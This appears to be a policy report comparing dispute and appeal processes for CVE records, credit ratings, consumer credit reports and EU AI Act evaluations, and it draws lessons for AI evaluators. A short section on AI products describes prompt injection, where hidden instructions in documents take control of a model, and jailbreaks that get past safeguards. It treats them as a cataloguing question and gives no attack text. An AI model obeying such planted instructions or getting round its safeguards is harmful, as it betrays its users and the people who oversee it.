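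VulDB, the database that is also a CNA, for example, marks its entry as disputed and adds the objector's own statement when it finds an objection reasonable, according to VulDB's *Dispute* (2025). It asks objectors to be brief and professional because the public will read their statements. It rejects the record only if the entry is entirely wrong.

Rejecting a record can also restart the argument. MITRE once told curl's maintainers, through Red Hat, that it would rather tag a record about curl as disputed than hand it over for them to reject. It thought the original reporter would probably dispute the rejection, which would confuse the public more than the tag would. That may be true, but it also means that a reporter can prevent a doubtful record from being rejected by threatening to keep arguing.

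### How often disputes succeed

CVE records don't carry an easily readable history of their own changes. To count disputes, runZero's author, Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE Program's board, ran a script over the change history of the programme's public files on 7 January 2026. The script sorted each year's records as follows:

| Year in the identifier | All records | Tagged DISPUTED when counted | Rejected after a dispute | Rejected after publication, without a recorded dispute | Rejected before publication |
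|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 69 | 517 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 108 | 547 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 85 | 1,545 |

There were 143 disputed records for 2023, 187 for 2024 and 138 for 2025, counting both those that still have the tag and those rejected after a dispute. That is between one record in 200 and one in 300. CNAs had rejected 12% of the disputed records from 2023, 44% of those from 2024 and 13% of those from 2025. runZero calls 2024 an outlier. The numbers are so small that one organisation rejecting a batch of bad records could explain that year's higher rate.

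An earlier count from a different source gave a similar share, about 0.5% of the records counted. In a discussion on the CVE Program's GitHub pages, jgamblin (2024) found 1,255 disputed records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's enriched copy of the catalogue.

Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the process is too much trouble for most people, because CNAs suppress complaints, or because most records are basically sound. We can't tell from his figures which explanation is right, because they cover only disputes that were tagged on a record. If a vendor complains and the CNA corrects the description, the record may never carry the tag. If the CNA dismisses the complaint and the vendor gives up, the record doesn't change. A dispute over a refusal to create a record isn't counted either, because there is no record to tag. The 2025 figures may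 also grow, since people had only a few days to dispute records from late December.

### curl as the complainant

curl has been on both sides of this process. In August 2023 its maintainers came across CVE-2020-19909, a record about an outdated version of their own software, which NVD had rated critical. Someone had apparently created it without telling them. Stenberg (2023), in *Re*, a message to curl's mailing list, described his attempts to have it rejected. He couldn't easily see which CNA had created it. He suspected MITRE, but couldn't find any public way to ask MITRE to reject a record for any reason. So he wrote a blog post, publicised it on social media and tried to "pull strings".

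The CVE Program's first dispute policy was then almost a year old, and it required every CNA to give the public a way to start a dispute. But a vendor can hardly use that right if it can't tell who issued the record. Stenberg's audience and contacts also helped him, and the maintainer of an obscure program would have had neither.

Less than eight minutes after Stenberg's message, Fuller (2023) replied on the same list that curl should become its own CNA, and offered to help. curl did so in early 2024. Anyone who wants a record about curl now has to persuade its maintainers first, whereas previously the maintainers had to persuade someone else that a record was wrong. The number of CNAs grew from 350 when curl joined to 450 by April 2025, according to *How the CNA thing is working out* (2025).

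### curl as the judge

Curl received the first challenge to one of its own decisions on 10 February 2026. Two months earlier, a finder had reported a bug in how curl checks that a website's security certificate matches the site's name. The maintainers fixed it on 8 December 2025 and added tests to stop it from coming back, but decided it didn't deserve a CVE record, so the finder took the matter to MITRE.

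The bug could hurt someone only if several unlikely things happened together. The user had to connect to an address beginning with a dot. The internet's normal naming system does not allow such addresses, so someone had to supply it another way, which would mostly require an attacker who already had access to the user's machine. The attacker also had to run an impostor site with a particular kind of certificate, and only some of the encryption libraries that curl supports were affected. The maintainers informally call such a risk "lower than LOW" because it falls below the lowest rating on their severity scale.

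MITRE asked the curl project three times to explain its decision: in February, on 28 May and on 15 June. Each time the project gave much the same answer and linked to the same public discussion. On 24 June, 134 days after the dispute reached curl, MITRE's Top-Level Root agreed that the bug was not a security vulnerability and called its own decision final.

The result looks right, but Stenberg and MITRE support it for somewhat different reasons. In his blog post, Stenberg accepts that there could be a tiny risk but argues that a record would do the world more harm than good. MITRE endorsed a shorter statement, that the bug is not a vulnerability because it needs a local attacker with privileges, which relies on a definition rather than on weighing harm against benefit. The difference matters because the rules tell a CNA to err on the side of creating a record when it can't reach a clear decision.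 MITRE reports that disputes of this kind are common when a CNA applies a "bug bar", a minimum level of risk below which it won't issue records. A decision that addressed the bug bar directly would have helped other vendors more.

### When a vendor's objection is wrong

Vendors don't always win these disputes. In January, the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, discussed a case in which a vendor CNA had decided that a reported problem was not a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed that decision on the researcher's behalf. MITRE's Top-Level Root put the two CNAs in touch, and they needed more time to review the problem with the researcher and the maintainer of the open-source software involved. The second CNA eventually published a record. The parties are anonymous in the minutes.

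The disagreement was partly about timing. The researcher's side seems to have expected a record within 72 hours of the report, but the board explained that the 72 hours start only after someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor that takes weeks to decide may be within the rules. Board members also complained that several organisations handle each dispute over email, which makes it hard to track a case or measure how well the process works.

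The hardest cases concern insecure default settings, where the vendor can truthfully reply that the product works as designed. Suppose a company's software runs computing jobs across many machines and accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it, and the manual tells customers to keep it on a private network. A researcher calls the missing password check a vulnerability, and the company disputes the record because it left the check out deliberately.

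The rules tend to favor the researcher. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it makes direct exploitation possible or would surprise users. They may make an exception if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. The CVE Program warns that these decisions may lead to more disputes than others.

Now suppose the record gets the DISPUTED tag, and a customer's scanner hides disputed records to reduce false alarms. The customer has exposed the software to the internet by mistake and gets no warning. The company disputed only who was at fault for the danger, but the scanner hides the record as if there were no danger.

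Some people interpret the tag in roughly this way. In the GitHub discussion, jgamblin suggested that a disputed record might not be useful because the vendor was unlikely to fix the flaw. But if the flaw is real, customers who will never get a fix have more reason to know about it, since they will have to protect the machine some other way. Beardsley recommends reading up on each disputed record before deciding what to do, and notes that there are few enough to study in days. That is sound advice for a company with a security team, but many organisations rely on their scanners because they don't have one.

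### Whether every dispute should end

Critics want the CVE Program to settle more of these disputes. In November 2025, a contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2025) complained that disputes "have no nuance", often stay open indefinitely and leave most readers unsure how to prioritise the record. The contributor proposed a separate kind of identifier for problems that people should know about but that are not vulnerabilities.

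The CVE Board (2025) had debated the same complaint a month earlier. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let users decide what to do based on how they use the product. The board asked a working group to list every open disputed record for review. The programme has also publicly defended open disputes. We Speak CVE's *CVE Record Disputes Explained* covers why some last indefinitely and why it is healthy to leave them visible to users.

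Both sides have a point, because the tag covers different kinds of disagreement. Whether the photo viewer can do anything worse than crash is a factual question that an expert with the file could probably answer, so leaving that record disputed for years would be a failure of the process. But whether the vendor or the customer is at fault for missing password protection depends on how people use the software, and a final ruling could mislead many of them. A short label for the type of disagreement, like the one in the 2017 email, would help readers tell these cases apart.

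The tag also doesn't distinguish a record that someone has challenged from one that nobody has checked. At another meeting, the CVE Board discussed a rising volume of unconfirmed reports, including AI-assisted findings and reports students submitted for coursework. One idea was to show separately whether anyone had validated a report and whether anyone had disputed it. A record with neither mark currently looks trustworthy, even if it rests entirely on the submitter's word.

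### Flaws in AI products

The CVE rules forbid CNAs from deciding whether to create a record based solely on a product's use of artificial intelligence. A working group has drafted a playbook on which flaws in AI products should get records. It covers problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model. The group told the board that most of these issues arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves.

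Jailbreaks fit the catalogue less well. Under the rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or limiting attacks should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A developer could plausibly argue that its model's safeguards are inherently imperfect, and that a prompt that occasionally defeats them deserves no record. A finder who couldn't point to a specific flaw would have to show that the safeguard hardly worked at all. The two sides would then be arguing about how often the safeguard fails, and the rules don't set a threshold.

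### Severity scores

A vendor may accept that a CVE record is accurate but object to how severe it makes the flaw look. Most readers judge severity by the CVSS score, which often comes from a different organisation than the one that created the record.

In December 2024 curl published CVE-2024-11053 and rated it low. The following Sunday, the maintainers learned that several websites were reporting a critical security flaw in curl (Stenberg, 2024, *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, curl mailing list). CISA had scored the same flaw at 9.1. In his weekly email, Stenberg (2024) explained that NVD used to score published records, but CISA now did this as an "authorized data publisher", a body that adds information to other organisations' records.

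Both sides can understand the code correctly and still reach scores that far apart. A CVSS scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula combines the answers. Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.1 (critical) if anyone on the internet can exploit it easily, without a login or any action by the victim, and can then read and alter all the data. If the scorer decides that the attack also needs unusual conditions, the score falls to 7.4 (high). If the victim also has to do something first, and the attacker can read only a little of the data and alter none, it falls to 3.1 (low).

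Those answers depend partly on how people use the product. Stenberg says curl's maintainers can't know this, so they rate a flaw from curl's point of view and expect some users to rate it differently. An outside scorer usually knows less about the code than the vendor does, and its scores will tend to be too high if it assumes the worst wherever it is unsure. The vendor, however, benefits from a low score.

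Vendors could fill in the scores themselves, but many don't. In August 2025 the CVE Program recognised 242 CNAs, about half of the total, for including a CVSS score and a standard classification of the flaw's cause in at least 98% of their recent records. MITRE, as the CNA of last resort, often omits scores because calculating them for another organisation's product takes a lot of effort.

The dispute process is poorly suited to this kind of disagreement. It begins with the CNA that owns the record, which for CVE-2024-11053 was curl itself. The maintainers could change their own description at any time, but they had to persuade CISA to change the 9.1 score.

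## What do credit-rating appeals show?

A credit rating is a rating agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale starts at AAA, the safest, and goes down in steps called notches (AA+, AA, AA− and so on). The borrower, called the issuer because it issues bonds, is usually the agency's paying customer. A lower rating usually means the issuer has to pay investors more interest. Like a vendor with a CVE record, an issuer can object to its rating, but it mostly does so in private, before the agency publishes.

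### Who pays and who decides

Moody's Investors Service's *Procedures and Methodologies Used to Determine Credit Ratings*, a filing with the US securities regulator, acknowledges that being paid by issuers creates a potential conflict of interest. Moody's forbids its analysts to discuss fees with issuers, so separate commercial staff do that. Agencies can also rate an issuer that hasn't requested a rating, if there is enough public information.

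The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), as later amended, goes further by barring agencies from charging fees that depend on the rating they give. An agency must also name any client that supplies more than 5% of its revenue and keep the working papers behind each rating for at least five years. These rules stop an issuer from paying extra for a better rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

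Committees set credit ratings, not individual analysts. Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023) describes a committee of five to nine voting members, usually with at least one from outside the sector or region under review. Two analysts recommend a rating and supply the evidence, including an analysis of what would change the result. The committee then decides by consensus, while Moody's uses a majority vote.

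Both agencies also let their own staff appeal. A Fitch committee member who can't accept the consensus has to start an internal appeal, and a new committee with at least two new voting members hears the case, typically within two business days. A committee member might object that a rating is too high, which an issuer will hardly ever do. AI evaluators could easily copy this by letting a staff member who thinks a model should not have passed send the case to colleagues before publication.

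### How an issuer appeals

When a rating committee decides to lower, say, a supermarket chain's rating from BBB to BBB−, the agency tells the chain and usually sends it a draft of the announcement, so that the chain can point out factual errors and confidential information. METR offers AI developers much the same kind of pre-publication review. Fitch considers the chain's comments but keeps full control of the text.

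An issuer has to appeal to get the rating itself changed, and at Fitch it has no right to an appeal. The chain must supply new information that Fitch considers relevant, such as an agreement it has just made to sell its warehouses and use the money to repay debt. A review panel decides whether the information warrants an appeal. If it does, a new committee meets, with the original chair, some of the original members and senior analysts who weren't on the first committee.

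Issuers may have little time to respond to a draft rating before it is published. The FCA's *Annex VII Issuance and Review of Credit Ratings*, a 2012 EU text in the UK financial regulator's handbook, has agencies explain how they notify issuers at least 12 hours before publication. An agency could therefore send a draft at 6 p.m. and publish at 6 a.m. the next day. Fitch now gives at least 24 hours, and Moody's sends its notice during the issuer's working hours almost everywhere. The 2012 text has agencies describe an appeal process only if they have one.

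Agencies keep these periods short partly because investors rely on the old rating in the meantime, and an issuer can profit from delay. If the chain is about to sell $500 million of ten-year bonds, and the downgrade would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, delaying the announcement until after the sale saves it $12.5 million over the life of the bonds. Capital Intelligence Ratings (2026) therefore rejects appeals intended only to delay a rating, "especially a downgrade", unless the issuer provides appropriate documents. If an appeal takes longer than two business days, Fitch can put an existing rating on Rating Watch, a public warning that the rating may change, which removes much of the benefit of stalling.

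In India, the securities regulator, SEBI, sets the deadlines. Acuite's *Policy for Appeal by Issuers against Rating being assigned to its Instruments* (2025) gives an issuer five working days to contest a first rating but only three after a committee meets to review an existing one. The shorter deadline makes sense because investors already hold bonds that carry the existing rating. Acuite hears only one appeal. The 2024 version of the policy also required new, material information and had a three-member forum screen each request. Infomerics, another Indian agency, is more generous. Under its *Policy for Appeal by Issuers/Borrowers* (2025), it accepts a new perspective on old information if the issuer answers the agency's reasoning point by point, and an issuer can ask to make its case to the committee in person.

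| Agency | Grounds for an appeal | Who admits it | Who rehears the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch Ratings | New or additional relevant information | A review panel | A new committee that includes the original chair and some original members |
| Moody's Investors Service | Material information not previously available or considered | The lead analyst and the committee chair | The rating committee, reconvened |
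| Capital Intelligence Ratings | Important new information, or clear evidence that the committee missed or misread something significant | The primary analyst and the committee chair | The rating committee, with a senior analyst from outside it where possible |
| Acuite, 2024 version | New and materially significant information | A three-member forum | A separate appeal committee |
| Infomerics | New information, a significant new development or a new perspective | Staff check the request against set criteria | One of two review committees, depending on the rating |

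The grounds for appeal matter more than the deadlines. Requiring new information keeps issuers from repeating themselves, but it also prevents them from appealing on the ground that the committee misjudged information it already had. AI developers would often need to appeal on that ground. When CORE-Bench's grader rejected "96.12", for example, the evaluator already had both the agent's answer and the correct one, so the developer would have had no new information to submit. Capital Intelligence's second ground for appeal would cover this case.

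The other weakness is that many of the people who hear an appeal made the original decision. At Moody's and Capital Intelligence, the analyst who led the rating also helps decide whether an appeal goes ahead. That analyst knows the file best and can spot irrelevant material quickly, but would have to admit to missing something to let the appeal proceed. At Capital Intelligence, the chair's opinion prevails if the committee disagrees, so one senior analyst from outside could be overruled even if most of the committee agreed with them.

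### Few appeals become visible

If an appeal changes a rating, Fitch says so in its announcement but leaves out the original decision. A reader would learn that the supermarket chain appealed and got a different result, but not that the committee had first chosen BBB−. Capital Intelligence also discloses appeals that changed a public rating. Neither agency's policy provides for announcing failed appeals, so investors can't work out how often issuers win.

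Moody's calls appeals "rare" but gives no number. Issuers may seldom appeal because most ratings are sound, or because the grounds are narrow and the deadlines short. They can also make their case before the agency decides, when managers meet the analysts, share forecasts and answer questions. An issuer that persuades the analysts at this stage has no reason to appeal, and no one outside the agency can see how its arguments affected the rating.

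Agencies have a reason to leave the original decision out of their announcements, because investors might treat a withdrawn BBB− as the agency's real opinion. An AI evaluator that kept a public log of objections would face the same risk with its draft verdicts.

### The 2011 downgrade of the United States

In the best-known dispute over a credit rating, the agency accepted that it had made an error but didn't change its verdict. On Friday 5 August 2011, Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the US Treasury a draft announcement lowering the country's rating from AAA to AA+. The Treasury found within hours that the draft overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion over ten years. S&P changed its figures but still announced the downgrade that night.

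The error concerned a baseline, a forecast of what the government would spend if the law didn't change. Congress had just passed the Budget Control Act, which limited discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. John Bellows, a Treasury official, explained the problem in a post republished by ENEWSPF (2011). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the official budget forecasts, had calculated that the act would save $2.1 trillion compared with a baseline in which discretionary spending grew with inflation, at around 2.5% a year. S&P subtracted the same $2.1 trillion from a baseline in which this spending grew with the economy, at just under 5% a year. Measured from that higher baseline, the act would save more than $4 trillion.

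A simplified example shows why the two growth forecasts can't be mixed. Suppose spending starts at 100 and the new law limits it to 115 in the tenth year. Growth of 2.5% a year would have taken it to 128, so the law saves 13. Growth of 5% a year would have taken it to 163, so the law saves 48. Subtracting 13 from 163 gives a spending forecast of 150, far above the legal limit.

Standard & Poor's (2011) published its projections of government debt before and after the correction:

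| Year | Debt in the first draft | Debt after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $14.7 trillion (81% of GDP) | $14.5 trillion (79% of GDP) |
| 2021 | $22.1 trillion (93% of GDP) | $20.1 trillion (85% of GDP) |

S&P argued that it bases ratings mainly on the next three to five years, and the correction lowered projected 2015 debt by only $272 billion. It said the correction had not meaningfully affected any of its main concerns, which were the level of debt, the direction of debt and politicians' unwillingness to deal with it.

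That is hard to accept for the direction of debt. The projected rise in debt between 2015 and 2021 was 12 points of GDP in the first draft but only six in the corrected figures. A post on the Tax Policy Center's website called S&P too dismissive for this reason, although it said that debt of 85% of GDP might still not deserve an AAA rating.

S&P had partly justified the downgrade by saying that the act saved about $2 trillion, when S&P had hoped for $4 trillion. Bellows argued that if a $2 trillion gap could help justify a downgrade, an error of the same size was reason to reconsider it. He also said S&P had removed a prominent economic argument from its announcement and made politics the main reason instead.

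Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) disputed that S&P had made an error, calling it a difference of opinion about future spending. The CBO had used the faster growth rate in an alternative forecast, which added $1.8 trillion to ten-year debt. That is a fair defence of the higher baseline as a forecast, but it doesn't justify subtracting savings that the CBO had measured against a different baseline. According to *US lays out argument against S&P downgrade*, S&P's head of sovereign ratings, John Chambers, said he agreed with the Treasury about the baseline.

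S&P's president, Deven Sharma, defended the decision in an interview reported by The Daily Beast (2011). He said debt would keep rising under either assumption, and that the government's resistance was "the same you would get from any other country or company". His defense was reasonable, because an agency that backed down whenever a powerful issuer found a mistake would be useless to investors, but an agency that had already made up its mind would give the same answer.

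Pre-publication review therefore corrected the numbers but could not show whether the verdict still followed from them. S&P had very little time, and no outside body could review its decision. The decision would have been easier to trust if the draft had stated what level of debt would have kept the rating at AAA, because readers could then have checked the corrected figures against that level. Before showing a developer its draft, an AI evaluator can make the same kind of check possible by writing down which findings its verdict depends on.

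### Issuers can go to another agency

An issuer that loses an appeal, or expects to, can look for a more favourable agency. This is called rating shopping, and it can push ratings up even if every agency is honest and unbiased. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and each rating is equally likely to be one notch too high, exactly right or one notch too low. If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the best, the published rating will be too high about 70% of the time. On average, it will be two thirds of a notch too high.

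Knowing that the issuer is comparing them can make the agencies less honest over time. An agency that is consistently half a notch stricter than the others will lose business even if it makes no identifiable mistake. The EU's rule on fees doesn't help, because the issuer is choosing which agency to pay, not paying more for a good rating.

Shopping for ratings is easiest with structured products, which pool many loans and divide the income into slices. The owners of the safest slice get paid first. If one agency would give an AAA rating to the first $70 million of a $100 million pool, and another to the first $75 million, the bank that created the pool can hire the second agency and sell $5 million more at the lowest interest rate. The bank can also redesign the pool until it gets the rating it wants, so it has little need to appeal. EU law bars rating analysts from suggesting how to design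 a product that their agency is expected to rate.

The best protection against issuers shopping for ratings is to publish the ratings they don't like. In India, an issuer can reject a first rating, but the rating agency Acuite then publishes it as "unaccepted" by a deadline set by SEBI, the securities regulator. The issuer can still hire another agency, but investors can see the rating it rejected. Moody's commits to publishing over an issuer's objection only when a published rating already exists, so a new issuer can more easily shop for a better rating.

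Issuers that already have a rating can also try to get rid of it. Fitch won't withdraw a rating just because the issuer asks, and when it does withdraw one, it publishes the final rating and the reason. But Fitch also withdraws ratings when it no longer has enough information, and it can't force an issuer to provide any. An issuer with few public records could therefore end an unwelcome rating by refusing to cooperate. Investors would at least learn of the withdrawal, whereas companies could leave METR's *Frontier Risk Report* project without a public announcement.

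### US insurance regulators can challenge high ratings

Most disputes in credit rating come from issuers who want a better grade, but US insurance regulators have created a process for disputing ratings they think are too high. Insurers invest their customers' premiums in bonds, and the riskier the bonds, the more capital they have to hold as a cushion against losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, automatically converts an agency's rating into its own measure of risk. If the rating is too high, the insurer holds too little capital.

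Mondaq reported that an NAIC committee voted in August 2024 to let the association's analysts challenge ratings they considered too optimistic, a proposal that was controversial in the industry. The NAIC gave final approval that November. The rating agency KBRA said in June 2026 that the process had missed its planned January start. It had been waiting for new software, but NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the software's basic functions now work. The power to challenge ratings is therefore too new to have much of a track record.

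An insurer defending the rating of a bond it owns gets far more time and protection than an issuer does in an ordinary appeal. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes the process in nine steps. For example, if an NAIC analyst or a state regulator thinks the A rating on a bond that a life insurer owns is unreasonable, and a committee of NAIC experts agrees, the insurer has 45 days to supply information and can get another 45. The analysts study the bond in full and send the insurer a written summary, and the insurer can bring in the issuer or the rating agency to help defend the rating.

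The experts then choose their own rating, and can proceed only if it differs from the agency's by at least three notches. If the agency's rating is A and the experts choose BBB+, two notches lower, the challenge ends. If they choose BBB, the challenge goes to a group of state regulators, who hear both sides, deliberate in private and vote. If the regulators uphold the challenge, the insurer can no longer use that rating to calculate its capital. The NAIC publishes an anonymised summary within 45 days, and the insurer can ask for the rating to be reinstated in a later year.

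This process separates the roles better than most of the agencies' own appeals do, because the analysts who bring the challenge don't vote on it. It also sensibly lets the challenge go ahead if the insurer sends nothing within 90 days, so nobody can block it by withholding information.

The three-notch rule protects insurers from arguments over small differences of judgment, but it also prevents regulators from using this process to correct a rating they are sure is two notches too high. An issuer that appeals to an agency, by contrast, can win an increase of a single notch. So even if both kinds of challenge worked perfectly, they would correct small errors only when the rating was too low.

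Rating shopping can also weaken the process. If regulators block one agency's rating, the insurer can still use another agency's rating of the same bond. The regulators could presumably challenge that one too, but they would have to start again. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect challenges only in the most egregious cases.

The regulators would find it hard to replace the agencies altogether. In 2023 they decided that NAIC staff should model the risk of collateralized loan obligations, which are bundles of company loans, instead of using agency ratings. They repeatedly postponed the change, and in August 2026 they proposed going back to the ratings after an outside study by actuaries. The NAIC's automatic conversions also depend on the agencies sending their ratings. Some agencies stopped sending them after hackers broke into NAIC systems that June, and the association had to suspend the conversions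 for weeks.

No one can be certain that a single rating was too high, because a risky borrower may still repay. Large groups of ratings are easier to check. If 1% of bonds with a certain rating should default within three years, a group of 1,000 should have about ten defaults, and 40 would be strong evidence that the ratings were inflated. According to NAIC's minutes, Fitch recommended judging agencies by this kind of evidence, as bank regulators in the EU and UK do, rather than by whether they agree with one another. Fitch has an interest in which method is used, but its argument is sound, since agencies that all make the same mistake will still agree. Evaluators of AI systems rarely have anything like a default rate for checking their verdicts on catastrophic risk.

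### Consumer credit reports

Researchers have also measured what happens when people dispute their credit histories. Three large credit bureaus compile reports on Americans' loans and payments, and lenders use scores based on those reports. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, to study how accurate the reports are. In February 2013, the FTC announced that 20% of consumers had a mistake in one or more of their reports.

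The sample was 1,001 people and 2,968 reports, according to Inside Privacy, and the most common errors involved accounts and debt collection. Hunton describes how the volunteers went through their reports with a study associate, who helped them to identify mistakes. The study then encouraged them to file disputes. Combining Hunton's figures with those in Orrick's *FTC Releases Results of Credit Reporting Study* (2013) and a table published by the Utah Legislature gives this picture:

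| Outcome | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Filed a dispute | 24% |
| Got a report changed | 21% |
| Saw their score change | Slightly over 10% |
| Had an error that could make them pay more for a loan or insurance | 5% |

At least four in five people who filed a dispute got something changed. The success rate is probably this high because of the kind of question they were disputing. A consumer might say that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which the lender's records can usually settle. An issuer that thinks it deserves BBB instead of BBB−, however, is disputing a forecast. AI developers can similarly expect to win many disputes over faulty answer keys and few over judgments about risk.

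Only about half of the people whose reports changed had their score change, and about a quarter had an error serious enough to cost them money. The rest corrected mistakes that made little practical difference. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that the original scores were badly wrong. A bureau may also accept a correction because checking it would cost more, so some changes may have removed true information.

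The credit industry drew a different conclusion from the same study, as the title of PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* suggests. The Utah table, for example, lists 2.2% of reports as having a costly error and 97.8% as materially accurate. Both figures are consistent with the FTC's, because each person has three reports and a small share of faulty reports can therefore affect a larger share of people. The 2.2% is more useful to a lender that looks at one report, but a consumer can't choose which report that will be and so has more reason to care about the 5%.

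Ordinary consumers dispute much less than the volunteers did. PR Newswire cites another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. In the FTC's study 24% did, at least six times the rate. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the volunteers had help and were searching for mistakes that might have built up over years. Still, the difference suggests that many people never notice errors in their reports or don't think complaining is worth the trouble. A low number of disputes is therefore weak evidence that a credit bureau, rating agency or AI evaluator is accurate.

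### Disputes filed in bulk

Credit bureaus complain that some credit repair firms, which charge consumers to improve their reports, dispute negative entries in bulk whether or not the entries are wrong. This can work if a bureau has to delete anything it can't verify in time. For example, if a firm disputes five accurate entries for each of 1,000 clients and the bureau fails to verify 5% of them by the deadline, it has to delete 250 accurate records of unpaid debts. Lenders will then think those clients are safer than they are.

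The bureaus have an interest in describing disputes as abusive, because each one costs them money to investigate. But the volume of disputes can also hurt honest consumers, because staff working through thousands of form letters have less time for someone whose report contains a stranger's debt.

Rating agencies can avoid this problem by allowing a single appeal and requiring evidence at the start, because an issuer has accountants and lawyers who can prepare a file in three days. The same rules would shut out many consumers, who already dispute too little. A bureau could instead make the first complaint easy and require new evidence only when someone disputes the same entry again. A firm could still dispute every entry once, but it couldn't keep resubmitting the same dispute until the bureau missed a deadline.

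## What appeal rights do the new AI audit laws give?

European Union law gives AI developers several chances to respond to an adverse finding and lets them challenge the most serious decisions in court. The audit laws that US states passed in 2026 mostly cover who may audit and what the auditor checks, and seem to leave disputes to contracts and ordinary lawsuits. Bills in the US Congress raise the question of whether the government must prove a model dangerous before blocking it or the developer must prove it safe. Most of these rules are too new to have a track record.

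### Certificates for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that identify people by their faces. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check them. If a notified body finds that a face recognition system it certified misidentifies too many people, Article 44 of the Act requires it to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available.

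Article 44 doesn't specify who hears the appeal, how long the developer has to file it, or whether the certificate stays suspended in the meantime. One notified body could bring in outsiders to rehear a case, while another could ask the same staff to look again, as some credit rating agencies do.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 44 unchanged but postponed the requirements that notified bodies will check. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products. Appeals will probably be rare before those dates.

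The amendments also made some appeals more complicated. The European Commission's AI Office is now responsible for certifying certain high-risk systems, including some that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has to give this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The new Article 75(1e) doesn't specify whether a developer who is refused a certificate would use the notified body's appeal procedure or challenge the Commission in court.

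### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will.

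Article 52 lets the developer argue in its notification that this particular model poses no such risk. The developer has the burden of proof, so the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The article doesn't suspend the extra duties while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that only thinks the Commission misread the original evidence can't meet this requirement, so it would have to go to court. Some rating agencies' appeal rules have the same limit. The developer may also have replaced the model before the six months are over.

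### When the Commission evaluates a model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its starting date as 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and all the access employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

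Switching off the logs keeps test questions secret, but it makes a later dispute harder. A developer needs a record of the run to show that the Commission's harness cut its model's answers short, and it may not have one. It can't see the Commission's file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, minus other parties' business secrets, but has no right to the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't specify whether full test logs count as internal, and many disputes over faulty measurement could depend on the answer.

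A developer can object earlier to the choice of expert. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts between the expert and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. But it can dismiss an expert because of a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The regulation doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. These rules keep developers from stalling, but a well-founded suspicion of bias may not be enough to get an expert dismissed.

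The regulation provides no separate appeal against an evaluation result. A developer can contest the result when the Commission tries to act on it, most obviously by imposing a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The answer can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The developer can ask for an extension, but only before the deadline.

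The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the Commission's unredacted file, but they can't share what they learn with the developer's own staff. An outside expert might notice a strange test result and be unable to ask the engineer who could explain it. The outside team has one week to request a version of a document that it can show the developer. These limits protect rivals and whistleblowers who gave the Commission information, but they work poorly in technical disputes where the people who know the model best work for the developer.

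After the developer has answered, the Commission has no fixed deadline for its decision, only a general limit of five years from the conduct in question. Each step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101 of the Act, so a developer that challenges a fine could pay more. Under the EU treaties, the developer normally has two months to bring a case, and the decision stays in force unless a court suspends it. The 2026 amendments gave similar rights to developers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including rights to preliminary findings, access to the file and court review of fines.

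### Urgent measures before a hearing

The Commission can act faster if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the rules, meaning the case looks sound before a full examination.
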